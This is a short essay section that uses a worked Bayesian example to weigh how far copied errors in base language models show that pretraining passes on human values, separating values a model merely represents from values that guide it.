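### How much the errors add to the case

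Copied errors are fairly good evidence that base models inherit values, if inheriting values means only representing them and being able to write like people who hold them. The errors show that pretraining absorbs patterns in what people write beyond the facts they state, and people's values leave many such patterns. In this weaker sense of inheritance, the argument doesn't require people to agree in their values or the model to be guided by any.

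Copied errors are much weaker evidence that a model inherits values that guide it. Suppose we start with a 30% chance that pretraining passes on little besides facts, a 40% chance that it also passes on habits such as errors but no guiding values, and a 30% chance that it passes on guiding values as well. Suppose also that the chance of finding copied errors is 30% in the first case and 90% in the other two. Finding them then raises the probability of guiding values from 30% to 37.5%.

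The copied errors raise the probability of guiding values only by making the facts-only view less likely. The odds between habits alone and habits with guiding values remain 4 to 3, because both views predict the errors equally well. More examples of copied errors could therefore raise the probability of guiding values to at most 3 in 7, or about 43%. Raising it further would require an observation that the two views predict differently, such as a base model that kept favouring honest outcomes when its text made dishonest ones more likely.
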